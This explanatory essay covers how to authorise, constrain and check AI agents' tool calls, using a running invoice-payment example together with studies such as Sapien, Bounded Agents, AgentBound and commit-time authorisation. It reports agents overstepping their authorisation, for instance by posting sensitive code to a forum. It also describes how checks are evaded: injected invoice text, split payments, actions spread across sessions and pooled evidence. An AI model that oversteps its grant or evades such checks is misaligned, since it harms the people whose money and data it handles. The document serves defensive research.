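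Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions that fall outside the authorization. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it is not authorized to post on the forum through the user's account. One agent posted a reply containing sensitive code, which exceeded its authorization, and then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

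The environment deliberately has no access controls to block the forbidden action, but agents can complete every task without going beyond the contract.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, 6,864 runs in total. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. In 1,209 runs (17.6% of all runs and 19.1% of completed ones), the agent completed the task but also overstepped. A company that measured only completion would have counted these runs as successes. GLM 5.3 completed almost as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol (94.8% compared with 95.7%) but overstepped more often (23.7% of runs compared with 15.4%). Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

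In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions planted in the material (17.6%). Ordinary pressures included vague instructions and permitted routes that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Oversteps were about as common when they caused no direct harm as when they did.

Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't establish that asking prevents oversteps, since agents may be most likely to ask when the boundary is easiest to see. The simulated user also always replied and always refused the forbidden action, which real users may not do. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent contacted the user, it did so only after its first overstep.

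Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep. They built the tasks around known oversteps, and everyday work probably offers fewer occasions to overstep. But their judging model checked only for the actions listed in each contract, so it would have missed any other oversteps.

Some of the boundaries are also debatable. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send the dates of their shows to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. A human annotator counted the extra details as an overstep, but the judging model did not. The instruction "send the dates" leaves unclear whether the AI agent may add such details, so a checking program would need a rule for deciding.

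### Turning a request into a rule

A language model can write such a rule, but an attacker who can influence the model can then write the rule. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built mainly at Google, that addresses this by having a model write a policy for the task before the agent starts work. This model sees the user's request and the tools' documentation, but no emails, web pages or invoices. A separate program then checks every tool call against the policy.

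One of their examples is the request "Pay my Acme invoice". In their notation, a policy for it could look like this:

`list_invoices@inv . send_money(recipient="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))`

The dot means "then", so the agent must list the invoices before it pays. `@inv` stores the result of the first call. The recipient must be Acme, and `on_invoice` is a short Python function that compares the proposed amount with the stored invoices. The policy blocks payments to other vendors, payments of invented amounts, and payments made before the agent has looked at the invoices. The agent learns the amount only while working, but the policy's author could still specify in advance where it must come from.

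The checking program turns the policy into a kind of flow chart and tracks every position in it that fits the calls so far. A new call runs only if it is a valid next step from one of those positions. Otherwise, the program reports to the agent which input failed which test, and the agent can try again.

This would have stopped the payment of invoice 4502, which contained the line "Overdue. Settle today". Mara asked the agent to match invoices against delivery notes, so a sensible policy would have included no payment tool, and it would have existed before the agent read that line. The Acme policy gives weaker protection because paying is part of the task. If an attacker adds a false Acme invoice to the list, a payment for its amount will match a stored invoice, and the policy will allow it.

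Two kinds of request need more than fixed tests. If Mara asks the agent to email a summary of a document, no Python function can determine whether the summary is faithful, so the policy can have another model answer a narrow yes-or-no question. The fixed tests still apply, so a wrong answer can't add a recipient. If Mara writes "Do the tasks on my to-do list", the policy lets the agent fetch the list, and the policy-writing model adds the missing rule once the list arrives. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence that rule. Tiffany and colleagues argue that Mara delegated the description of the work to the list, which seems right, though she may not know who can edit it.

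Sapien treats the request as the measure of what is permitted. It has no test of whether the requester was entitled to make the request, so if Mara asked for a payment above her own limit, the policy would allow it. A complete check therefore needs a second limit, and both Shajari and Muruaga provide one. Shajari sets a ceiling, declared by the principal, which the agent's current authority can never exceed. Muruaga requires the declared task to lie inside the granted scope when the session begins. What the agent may do is then the overlap:

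permitted actions = actions the request calls for ∩ actions the grant covers

### What Sapien stops and what it costs

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two existing sets of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks involving office work, chat, travel and banking. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks that use 32 applications. The researchers compared Sapien with an agent that had no policy and with an allowlist, which permits or denies each tool for the whole task and ignores the tool's inputs.

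For the security test, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no question to a model got the attacker's preferred answer. The percentages below are therefore shares of attacks that the policies rule out. Ranges cover four models.

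| Attacks tested | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash only | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on 20 tasks | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks there need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools the task requires, and the gap between the two methods is much wider on those attacks. They are also closer to what the accounts agent faces, since it must have a payment tool.

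Sapien only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. On AgentDojo, it completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than an agent with no policy, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, it succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. It had a larger effect on time. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy, and on the short AgentDojo tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time.

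When Sapien caused a task to fail, the policy was usually too narrow. The policy's author can't see the data, so it guesses. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". Another rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the system stored the rent as a one-time payment. An agent is more likely to recover from a block if it can do the task another way. It can search for a file in several ways, for example, but can change a scheduled payment in only one. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of the blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, a permitted call followed only 17 of 54 denials, mostly because the policy had blocked the payment or email that the task was about.

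Policies that are too broad cause no error message, so they are harder to notice. One policy limited which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not limit who the new recipient could be. Another misspelled the name of an input, so the real input had no limit. Some policies for writing files specified the folder but not the file. These mistakes accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon and about 2% of those on AgentDojo. Most of the other successful attacks depended on content, such as a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write.

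A vague request produces a wide policy even when the model makes no mistake. "Handle my inbox" permits almost any email action. If there are two Bobs, "Reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, and one may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such requests and ask the user first. This seems necessary for consequential actions, because otherwise a vague request moves actions Mara never considered from the unspecified class to the permitted one.

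### Three payments that add up

Several actions can each be within scope but together fall outside it. Suppose Mara reserves the decision on a 14,400-euro invoice for herself because she disputes part of it. The accounts agent then settles the whole invoice in three payments of 4,800, 4,900 and 4,700 euros. Each payment goes to a listed supplier and is below the limit of 5,000 euros per payment. If the agent pays nothing else that week, it also stays under the weekly limit of 20,000 euros.

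A running total for each invoice would catch the second payment:

already paid on this invoice + proposed payment ≤ 5,000

The first payment brings the total to 4,800 euros and passes. The second, for 4,900 euros, would bring it to 9,700 and fails. By then, 4,800 euros have already gone towards an invoice that Mara had reserved. Applying her limit to the invoice's full amount is better because it stops all three payments. The running total is still worth keeping in case the agent pays the same small invoice twice. Neither rule helps if the supplier bills one order as three invoices. The system would then have to add up payments by order or by supplier, and Mara would have to say which.

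Muruaga builds a general system for checking calls against what came before. It keeps a record of the session outside the model, where the agent can't alter it. A scope has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted action types A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of action types X. When one principal delegates to another, the scopes combine as follows:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

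Permissions shrink at each delegation step, as attenuation requires, while the list of forbidden combinations grows. A typical combination is reading confidential documents and then sending external email. An agent may have good reasons to do either, but doing both can leak the documents. Longer forbidden sequences cover indirect leaks, such as reading a document, copying it into a new file and sharing that file.

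For every call, the checker runs six tests, and the call must pass them all:

1. The agent has a verified place in the chain of principals.
2. The action is in scope, completes no forbidden combination, and leaves the session within its budgets.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. If the action's impact exceeds a threshold, it has an approval for that exact action.
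5. The system can record the action.
6. The action fits the task declared at the start.

If the information needed for a test is missing or ambiguous, the call fails. Muruaga also proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce an outcome the policy rules out, provided that each such outcome requires some pair of actions and the policy forbids that pair. The checker would refuse the second action because the first would already be in the record. This guarantee depends on the list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in a test of 544 attempted data thefts, the share that succeeded rose from 0% to 39.9%.

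This design would handle Mara's three payments badly. Its budgets cover things like irreversible effects and computing cost, but none tracks the total euros paid. In one of Muruaga's tests, the system blocks the third transfer under a budget of two. With Mara's payments, that budget would let 9,700 euros through, and it would also block a third legitimate invoice. Muruaga leaves the checking of individual inputs, such as amounts, to other tools. The record also ends with the session, so an agent can get through by spreading forbidden steps over several sessions, as one of the planned attacks did. A Sapien policy has a similar limit because it covers only one task. Tracking Mara's totals requires a ledger that persists across sessions and tasks.

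### What Bounded Agents blocked, and the lost work

To test the system independently of any model's resistance to manipulation, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. Across 609 pairings of AgentDojo tasks and attacks, the results depended on the kind of attack:

| Aim of the attack | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|
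| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, by type of task | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a false calendar entry when the task involved writing to the calendar. A record of earlier actions is little help against attacks that need only one harmful action, and 60.4% of a separate set of 510 such attacks succeeded.

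The system also stopped legitimate work. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairings of tasks and attacks. With every rule enforced and no one available to approve anything, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points. Banking had the largest drop, from 68.8% to 50.0%. When a simulated person approved the actions that were waiting only for approval, the overall drop was 8.6 points. That figure doesn't account for the delay and hesitation of a real person, because the simulated one approved instantly.

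These losses look worse than Sapien's one to five tasks in 97, but the two tests used different models, and Sapien's ran without attacks. Muruaga also compared the system with Progent, another policy system, which used hand-written rules. Both stopped every attack in that comparison and completed about the same share of tasks. The evidence for checking combinations of calls is therefore strongest where leaks need two steps, and it doesn't show that this method beats careful rules for individual calls.

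### Accounts and credentials acquired during a task

The designs so far assume the agent's tools are fixed, but an agent can acquire new ones while it works. Suppose Brandt Paper requires customers to register on its website to download invoices, and Mara lets the accounts agent register. The new login also lets the agent order paper on 30 days' credit. Mara has not permitted orders, since her grant covers paying invoices and she agreed to the registration so that the agent could download them.

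Zhu and Wang analyse this gap. In their main example, an agent is permitted to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The price, payment and delivery are all in order, but the provider returns an administrator credential with access to external networks. The purchase records would look the same if the credential had been read-only, so the system has to examine the credential itself to detect the problem.

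Zhu and Wang therefore put a new authorisation decision between delivery and use:

1. The system authorises the purchase or registration and reserves any money it needs.
2. It sends the request to the provider.
3. Whatever comes back goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
4. The system finds out from the provider what the new account or credential can actually do.
5. It compares those powers with the agent's grant, taking into account everything else the agent has acquired.
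6. If they fit, the agent receives a reference through which it can make requests, while the credential itself stays with the system. The system checks each later use again.

In Mara's case, a login that can place orders would fail step 5, so the agent would have to request one that can only download. Permission to acquire an account implies permission to use it for the purpose that justified acquiring it, since there would otherwise be no point in having it. Any other actions the account makes possible still need permission from someone with the authority to grant it.

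A spending limit would miss some of these cases. An agent allowed one active helper could register four free ones under different names. An agent could also get a refund for a credential that still works, restoring its budget while keeping the power it bought. Zhu and Wang's system traces aliases to whoever controls them and counts a credential as live until someone disables it. It also adds up acquisitions across all current grants with the same issuer, controller and policy version, so an agent can't reset a limit by getting a new grant.

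In tests on prepared event sequences, the system accepted all 20 legitimate ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Another 18 cases tested the steps leading up to the start of a real software container. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones produced an unauthorised request to start a container. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases to exercise their own rules, so the results mainly confirm that the program follows the design. The harder requirement falls on providers, who must supply trustworthy information about what a credential can do and a way to keep it out of the agent's hands. If Brandt Paper's website emails a password to the agent, the system can't offer either protection, and under Zhu and Wang's rules the agent may not use the account.

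## Obligations: what must be done before and after a permitted action

Suppose Brandt Paper sends invoice 4516, for 3,200 euros. Mara's grant covers the payment in every respect. Her company also requires whoever pays an invoice to first match it to its purchase order, the document the company used to order the goods. This matching is an obligation, a duty attached to a permitted action. If the agent hasn't done it, the payment should wait, even though the grant is valid.

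### Permissions, duties and conditions

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, divide an access decision into three kinds of test. Authorizations compare facts about the requester and the object with a set of rules, for example whether the supplier is on the list. Obligations ask whether someone has done a required act. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. For Mara's agent, the tests combine like this:

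payment allowed ⇒ grant covers it ∧ duties due by now are met ∧ conditions hold

The arrow runs one way only. Each test is necessary, and passing one doesn't make up for failing another.

An agent can fulfill an unmet duty itself, but it can't change a failed condition. If invoice 4516 is unmatched, the agent can match it and try again. If it is past 17:00 on Friday, the agent can only ask Mara for a new grant. Park and Sandhu describe conditions as outside the direct control of individual users. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, since a network address can count as a fact about the user or as a condition on location. Which label is used matters little as long as the permission check includes the test.

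They write each duty as a triple: who must act, on what, and how. Here the triple is (accounts agent, invoice 4516, match to purchase order). Someone other than the requester may have to act. In their example, a parent must agree before a child can join an online community. Mara could likewise require the warehouse to confirm that the paper has arrived.

### Before, during and after a payment

| When | Mara's requirement | What a check can do |
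|---|---|---|
| Before each payment | match the invoice to its purchase order | refuse to pay until the record shows a match |
| During a batch of payments | keep the week's total within 20,000 euros | refuse the payment that would exceed it |
| After each payment | enter it in the ledger and notify Mara the same day | detect that the entry or notice is missing |

A duty that falls due beforehand is the easiest to enforce, because the check only has to look back. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) expresses such duties as rules about the record of events, in which a risky action requires a matching event earlier on. For an invoice i:

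pay(i) → matched(i) at some earlier point in the record

The same invoice i must appear on both sides of the rule. If the rule required only that the agent had matched some invoice, a match made in the morning would count for an unrelated payment that afternoon. The study notes that precise rules also need a time window, since a match made in March may no longer hold if someone changes the purchase order in June.

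The entry in the record must also be trustworthy. If the accounts agent can write "matched" into the record, the check confirms only that the agent made the claim. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists three things that any such assurance depends on: correct obligations, a check on every consequential action, and reliable attribution of this evidence. In Mara's case, the program that compares the invoice with the order should write the entry.

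The weekly budget looks like a duty, but Park and Sandhu would class it as an authorization. Their nearest example is prepaid credit for digital content. The system compares the credit with the price, and if the credit is sufficient, subtracts the price and grants access:

allowed ⇒ credit ≥ price, then credit := credit − price

Suppose the agent works through a batch of payments of 4,500, 3,800, 4,900, 2,600, 3,700 and 1,200 euros. The first five add up to 19,500 euros and leave 500, so the check refuses the sixth. A true duty during the batch would be something the agent has to keep doing, such as maintaining a live feed to the company's fraud monitor. Park and Sandhu's example is a free internet service that requires users to keep an advertising window open and disconnects them if they close it. Stopping the batch if the feed closes would prevent further payments but wouldn't reverse those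 already made.

*Specifying a Usage Control System*, which covers a later extension of the model, identifies continuous control, obligations and concurrency as difficult to specify. Concurrency is hard in the case of the budget because two payments running at once can each read the balance before the other subtracts from it, so both can pass when there is only enough money for one.

Park and Sandhu call duties that fall due after the action "global obligations" and mostly leave them out of their core model. One of their examples is a library subscriber who must file a monthly report. A missing report can't affect last week's access, but the library can refuse the next request.

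### Duties returned with a decision

XACML is the longest-established standard for attaching duties to decisions. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an enforcement point sends each request to a separate decision point, which evaluates the policies and can return "Permit" with a list of obligations. The enforcement point may then allow the action only if "it understands and it can and will discharge those obligations". For invoice 4516, the decision point might return "Permit, and enter the payment in the ledger". An enforcement point with no connection to the ledger would have to refuse the payment.

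The standard doesn't define specific duties, so whoever writes Mara's policy and whoever builds the enforcement point have to agree on what "notify Mara" means, including which address to use and what to do if the message bounces. A policy can also return advice, which the enforcement point may ignore, so expressing a legal duty as advice makes it optional.

Obligations can also accompany a refusal, such as a duty to tell Mara that the agent tried to pay an unlisted supplier. Under a literal reading of the standard, the basic enforcement point denies access only if it can also carry out that duty, which would leave the result unclear when Mara's mail server is down. A "deny-biased" enforcement point is the sensible choice for payments because it avoids this problem by refusing every request unless it receives a permit whose duties it can meet.

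A reply in OASIS's 2012 mailing-list thread *XACML 3.0 Obligations* points out that the decision point receives no report of whether the enforcement point complied with an obligation. The decision point's log can therefore show "Permit" for a payment that never ran, so an auditor also needs the enforcement point's log.

Newer policy languages often leave out obligations. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), neither Cedar nor Rego, another language for access rules, can express them. The paper describes middleware that adds them. In its example, an agent may install software on a managed computer if it accepts an obligation to notify the chief information security officer. The middleware permits the installation and includes the obligation in the result it returns to the agent. The agent can still fail to send the notice, so a separate component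 registers the obligation with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it.

### When a later duty fails

When an action is irreversible, a builder can have the program do some of the later duties first. The payment program can write a ledger entry marked "pending" before it contacts the bank and change it to "paid" afterwards. If the ledger is down, the payment waits. The program can also put Mara's notice in a queue that keeps retrying.

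Another option is to check the agent's plan for missing duties. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an engine that does this for assistants in cars. It estimates the state the agent's proposed actions would leave the car in, then works out which other actions the policy requires. In one example, the engine approves the plan only after the agent adds two actions that close the windows. A similar engine would send back a plan to pay invoice 4516 without a ledger entry or a notice. This check would confirm that the plan includes the required duties, but the ledger entry could still fail after the payment had gone through.

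Suppose that happens. The payment was permitted when the agent made it, and a missing ledger entry doesn't make it unauthorised in retrospect. Mara's books are wrong, however, and the system should respond in a fixed way:

1. Retry the ledger entry, and never the payment.
2. At the deadline, tell Mara by a different route from the one that failed.
3. Hold any further payments that carry the same duty until someone has put the ledger right.
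4. Treat any attempt to get the money back as a new consequential action. Cancelling the order or demanding a refund from Brandt Paper may do more harm than the missing entry, and Mara's grant covers neither.

If the company can't tolerate even one unrecorded payment, the system has to record each payment before making it. Some duties can't be checked at all. Shajari warns that writing a requirement into a policy does not guarantee protection if the system cannot reliably observe or enforce it. A program can confirm that it sent Mara a notice, but not that she understands the week's spending.

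### AgentBound's three judgements

Duties on one payment can come from several places, since the company, Mara and the bank may each have requirements. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a framework called AgentBound that keeps these sources apart. Three judgements precede every consequential action:

- **The delegation** determines whether the agent has permission for this kind of action, on this target and within its spending limit.
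- **The owner's rules**, which Kaul and colleagues call a behavioural constitution and which the owner signs, determine whether the action fits what the owner wants in the present circumstances.
- **The site's contract** states what the action does at the receiving end: how risky it is, who will see the result and whether anyone can reverse it.

Each judgement consists of a verdict, limits, duties and a reference to the policy version behind it. The engine combines judgements by taking the strictest verdict, as Xu and colleagues' monitor does. The engine's verdicts, from least to most strict, are permit, review and deny. The limits and duties from every judgement all apply, so no judgement can loosen another.

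Suppose Brandt Paper changed its bank account last week. Mara requires a person to look at any payment to an account less than 30 days old.

| Source | Finding on invoice 4516 | Verdict | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | listed supplier, 3,200 euros is under the limit | permit | none |
| Mara's rules | the account is one week old | review | sign-off by Mara |
| Bank's contract | instant transfer, irreversible | permit | store the bank's reference |
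| Combined | | review | sign-off and stored reference |

An ordinary permission check would have allowed the payment immediately. Kaul and colleagues give a similar example. An advertising agent wants to launch a campaign. The delegation permits it, but the owner's rules call for a review, so the outcome is a review in which a human must sign off.

Invoice 4471 exceeds the delegation, so the combined verdict is "deny". Mara can change that only with a new grant, not with a sign-off under her own rules. If a system uses one "approve" button for both, it should make clear whether she is signing off or making a new grant.

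An action may run only if the combined verdict is "permit" and every duty is met, but the verdict in the advertising example is "review". Kaul and colleagues don't explain how the sign-off changes the verdict from "review" to "permit". Presumably the engine evaluates the action again with the sign-off on record, but a builder would have to decide that.

The engine then issues a receipt that contains the action, the judgements, the outcome and the exact versions of the delegation, rules and contract. The agent signs it, and AgentBound signs over the agent's signature, so any later change to the contents makes verification fail. An auditor can fetch the old policy versions and rerun the decision. Because the engine creates the receipt as soon as it decides, the receipt can show why the agent was allowed to pay invoice 4516, but a separate record has to show that the money moved and that Mara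 got her notice.

Kaul and colleagues have defined a benchmark for AgentBound but not yet published results from it. They acknowledge that AgentBound is only as good as its rules and contracts. Because it takes the strictest verdict, one badly written rule is enough to block legitimate work.

### Gates for domain rules

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested a simpler design, small programs called gates, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench (tau-squared bench), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The airline's policy exists only as a document that the agent has been told to follow. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one to cancel a ticket that the policy says the agent may not cancel. In 78% of the failures observed with the cheaper of the two models, the booking database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error.

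A gate is a function that reads but never writes:

g(tool, inputs, state of the database) → allow or reject

When the agent proposes to cancel a booking, the gate looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already taken. It then compares them with a coded version of the policy, without using a language model. As with Uchibeke's check, a rejected call doesn't run and the agent receives the reason.

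Reddy and colleagues used four gates, and later compared the changes that each gate blocked with the benchmark's correct solutions:

| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | cancellations that the policy forbids | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | wrongly priced free bags and forbidden removals of bags | 42 | 2 (5%) |
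| Passenger count | any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

"Read before write" is a prior duty with the same form as Mara's matching rule. The other three test facts in the database.

The gates raised the share of tasks completed correctly:

| Model and test | Without gates | With gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
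| gpt-4o-mini, replication, 750 runs | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2, 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

As expected, most of the gain came on the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where gpt-4o-mini's successes rose from 18 to 43 of 130 runs. On the other 24 tasks they rose from 56 to 62 of 120, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, and the share of tasks it got right in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16, because the gate checks the database and doesn't rely on what the customer says.

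This is good but narrow evidence that a check can improve an agent's work as well as restrain it, in contrast to the losses under Muruaga's system. The replication used new random seeds on the same 50 tasks, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates with the same policy in view, so nobody knows how well the gates would work on new tasks. Nobody has replicated the gpt-5.2 result, and that model is older than the GPT-5.6 models behind the July deletions. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether repeating the rules forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. Some of the gain may come from the reasons that the gates return, which show the agent what to fix.

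### What the gates got wrong or missed

Even with the gates, gpt-4o-mini failed in 58% of runs. A gate stops a wrong change but can't make the agent find the right one. In one task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same rejection and failed all five times. Agents did much better in the simulated deliveries of *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification*, where enforcement cut violations from 77% to zero, and 80.5% of the refused runs still ended in a permitted delivery. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but recovering from a refusal depends on whether a permitted alternative exists and whether the agent can find it.

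The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections. Its decisions were perfectly repeatable, but repeatability doesn't help when the coded rule misstates the policy. Reddy and colleagues also tested a slightly larger set of five gates, removing each in turn. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, and removing any of the others raised it. They conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the gain. But the gain was 12 points, and removing that gate lowered the success rate by only 2, so either the remaining gates catch some of the same errors or the conclusion is too strong.

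Gates are of little use where the tools already enforce the policy. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools refuse forbidden orders, and adding gates reduced the number of successes from 40 to 37 of 64. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected retries. A company that controls its own payment tool would do better to put the matching rule inside the tool.

The gates also fail open, so if one crashes, the change goes through. This prevents a programming error from blocking customers, but for payments it is safer to block the action when the check fails to run, as Uchibeke's check does.

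A gate also can't check whether the paper that arrived is of acceptable quality, because the database doesn't record that. The gate runs only when the agent proposes a change. If the agent pays invoice 4516 and never proposes the ledger entry, no gate runs, and detecting the omission requires a timer with a deadline.

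## Whether permission still holds when the action takes effect

Mara has approved the payment of 18,400 euros for invoice 4471. At 16:00 the accounts agent reads her approval and starts to prepare the transfer. At 16:10 the warehouse tells her that half the goods are damaged, and she withdraws the approval. At 16:12 the agent releases the payment, relying on the approval it read at 16:00. The supplier, the amount and the bank account have not changed since she approved the payment, so a program that only compares the payment with the invoice finds nothing wrong.

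### The gap between checking and acting

A permission check can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, and it is an old problem in file systems, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues explain in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026). A program with special privileges checks that a user may write to the file at a certain path, then opens that path. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to another one between these two steps, the program writes to a file it never checked. Programmers deal with this by keeping a reference to the opened file instead of looking up its path again, or by combining the check and the use in a single operation.

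The gap is longer with agents because a language model has to generate the next step in between. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it not having changed. Merging such pairs of calls in the chat tasks cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Jiang and colleagues found that the same weakness was common among ten open-source browser agents. While the model is generating its next action, an advertisement may load over the intended button and receive the click. Checking the page again just before the click cut the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

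Both remedies make a bad outcome less likely but don't rule it out. A second check at 16:12 would catch a withdrawal at 16:10, but not one that arrived just after the check. An approval can also go unused for hours, which gives Mara time to change her mind.

### Commit-time authorisation

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes making the decision at the last point where a system can still withhold the effect, called the commit boundary. For Mara's company, this is the moment when its payment service sends the transfer to the bank. The payment service has to check the permission and release the money in one indivisible step. It can lock the relevant records until it has finished, so that permission can be withdrawn only before the check or after the payment. Earlier checks are provisional, but they are still useful because the agent learns sooner that a payment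 will fail.

Five kinds of evidence have to hold at the commit boundary:

| Evidence | What must be true | For invoice 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | it is live and names this exact effect | Mara's approval stands |
| Premises | the facts the approval relied on are unchanged | the amount due and the supplier's bank account are as she saw them |
| Dependencies | the steps that had to come first are complete | someone has matched the invoice to its purchase order |
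| Binding | the request about to run is the permitted one | payee, sum and invoice number agree with the approval |
| Eligible path | nobody has cancelled or replaced the process making the request | the payment run is still active |

At 16:12 the grant is missing, and the payment service refuses the payment even if everything else is in order.

To state the rule in symbols, let x be the state of the world at the commit boundary together with the exact effect about to happen. A justification J is a bundle of evidence of these five kinds. In slightly simplified notation:

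Valid(x, J) = Complete(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(grant) ∧ Current(premises) ∧ Ready(dependencies) ∧ Bound(request) ∧ Eligible(path)

"Complete" means that J contains every item the policy requires, once each. A policy can do without premises, dependencies or a path condition, but always needs a grant and a binding. "Trusted" means that each item comes from the service responsible for that kind of fact, so the agent can't vouch for Mara's approval itself. "Coherent" means that every item names J as the bundle it belongs to. The remaining five conditions are the rows of the table. If 𝒞 is the set of justifications on offer, then

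CTA(x, 𝒞) = there is a J in 𝒞 for which Valid(x, J) holds

In words, the effect may go ahead if at least one justification meets every condition at that moment. CTA stands for commit-time authorisation.

One valid justification is enough, so Mara's withdrawing her approval does not prohibit the payment. Suppose the finance director had also approved invoice 4471. When Mara withdraws her approval, the director's still stands and the payment goes out. That is right if she withdrew because the payment was no longer her responsibility, but wrong if she withdrew because the goods were damaged. To stop the payment in the second case, the company needs both approvals to depend on a premise such as "no open dispute on this invoice", so that a dispute invalidates them both.

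### Two approvals that don't add up to one

The requirement that evidence be coherent addresses a failure that Santos-Grueiro calls evidence pooling. His example is a change to ticket 42 in a work-tracking system. The ticket gets a new version number whenever someone edits it. An approver gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, an approver gives approval 4 for that version and later revokes it, while approval 3 stays live.

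| Evidence offered | Is the grant live? | Is the version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 with its own version, 7 | yes | no |
| Approval 4 with its own version, 8 | no | yes |
| Approval 3 with the version from approval 4 | yes | yes |

A program that tests each requirement separately looks for a live grant and finds approval 3. It then looks for evidence that matches the current version and finds the record from approval 4. Both items are genuine and up to date, so the program allows the change, even though no live approval covers version 8.

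The rule requires a single justification that meets every requirement, but the faulty program establishes only that each requirement is met by some justification, which may be a different one each time.

An approval is a judgement about a particular situation. Suppose version 7 of a supplier's invoice shows the old bank account and version 8 shows a new one. Mara approved payment to the old account. A colleague approved payment to the new account, then withdrew that approval when the account looked suspicious. A system that pooled this evidence would send the money to the new account, even though nobody now supports paying it.

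Pooling can happen without forgery if a component gathers evidence item by item, which is a natural way to write such a program. In a test that Santos-Grueiro constructed, his check rejected the pooled evidence because the items named different justifications. With that one check removed, the change went through. However, he has found pooling only in cases he built himself, not in any of the product failures he collected. For the ticket, a simpler remedy is to have the grant name the version directly, as he does in one of his own workloads. The labels are worth adding when the facts come from several services and the approver can't vouch for them all.

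### Seventeen advisories

To find out whether real products have these problems, Santos-Grueiro searched published security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. He kept 17 in which a product could carry out an action that the approval did not cover. The products have since been fixed.

In five of them, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. If an OpenClaw user approved running a script, the approval still counted after someone rewrote the script. OpenClaw could also run a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy that allowed it. In Cursor, an approved entry for a tool server stayed approved after someone edited the command it ran.

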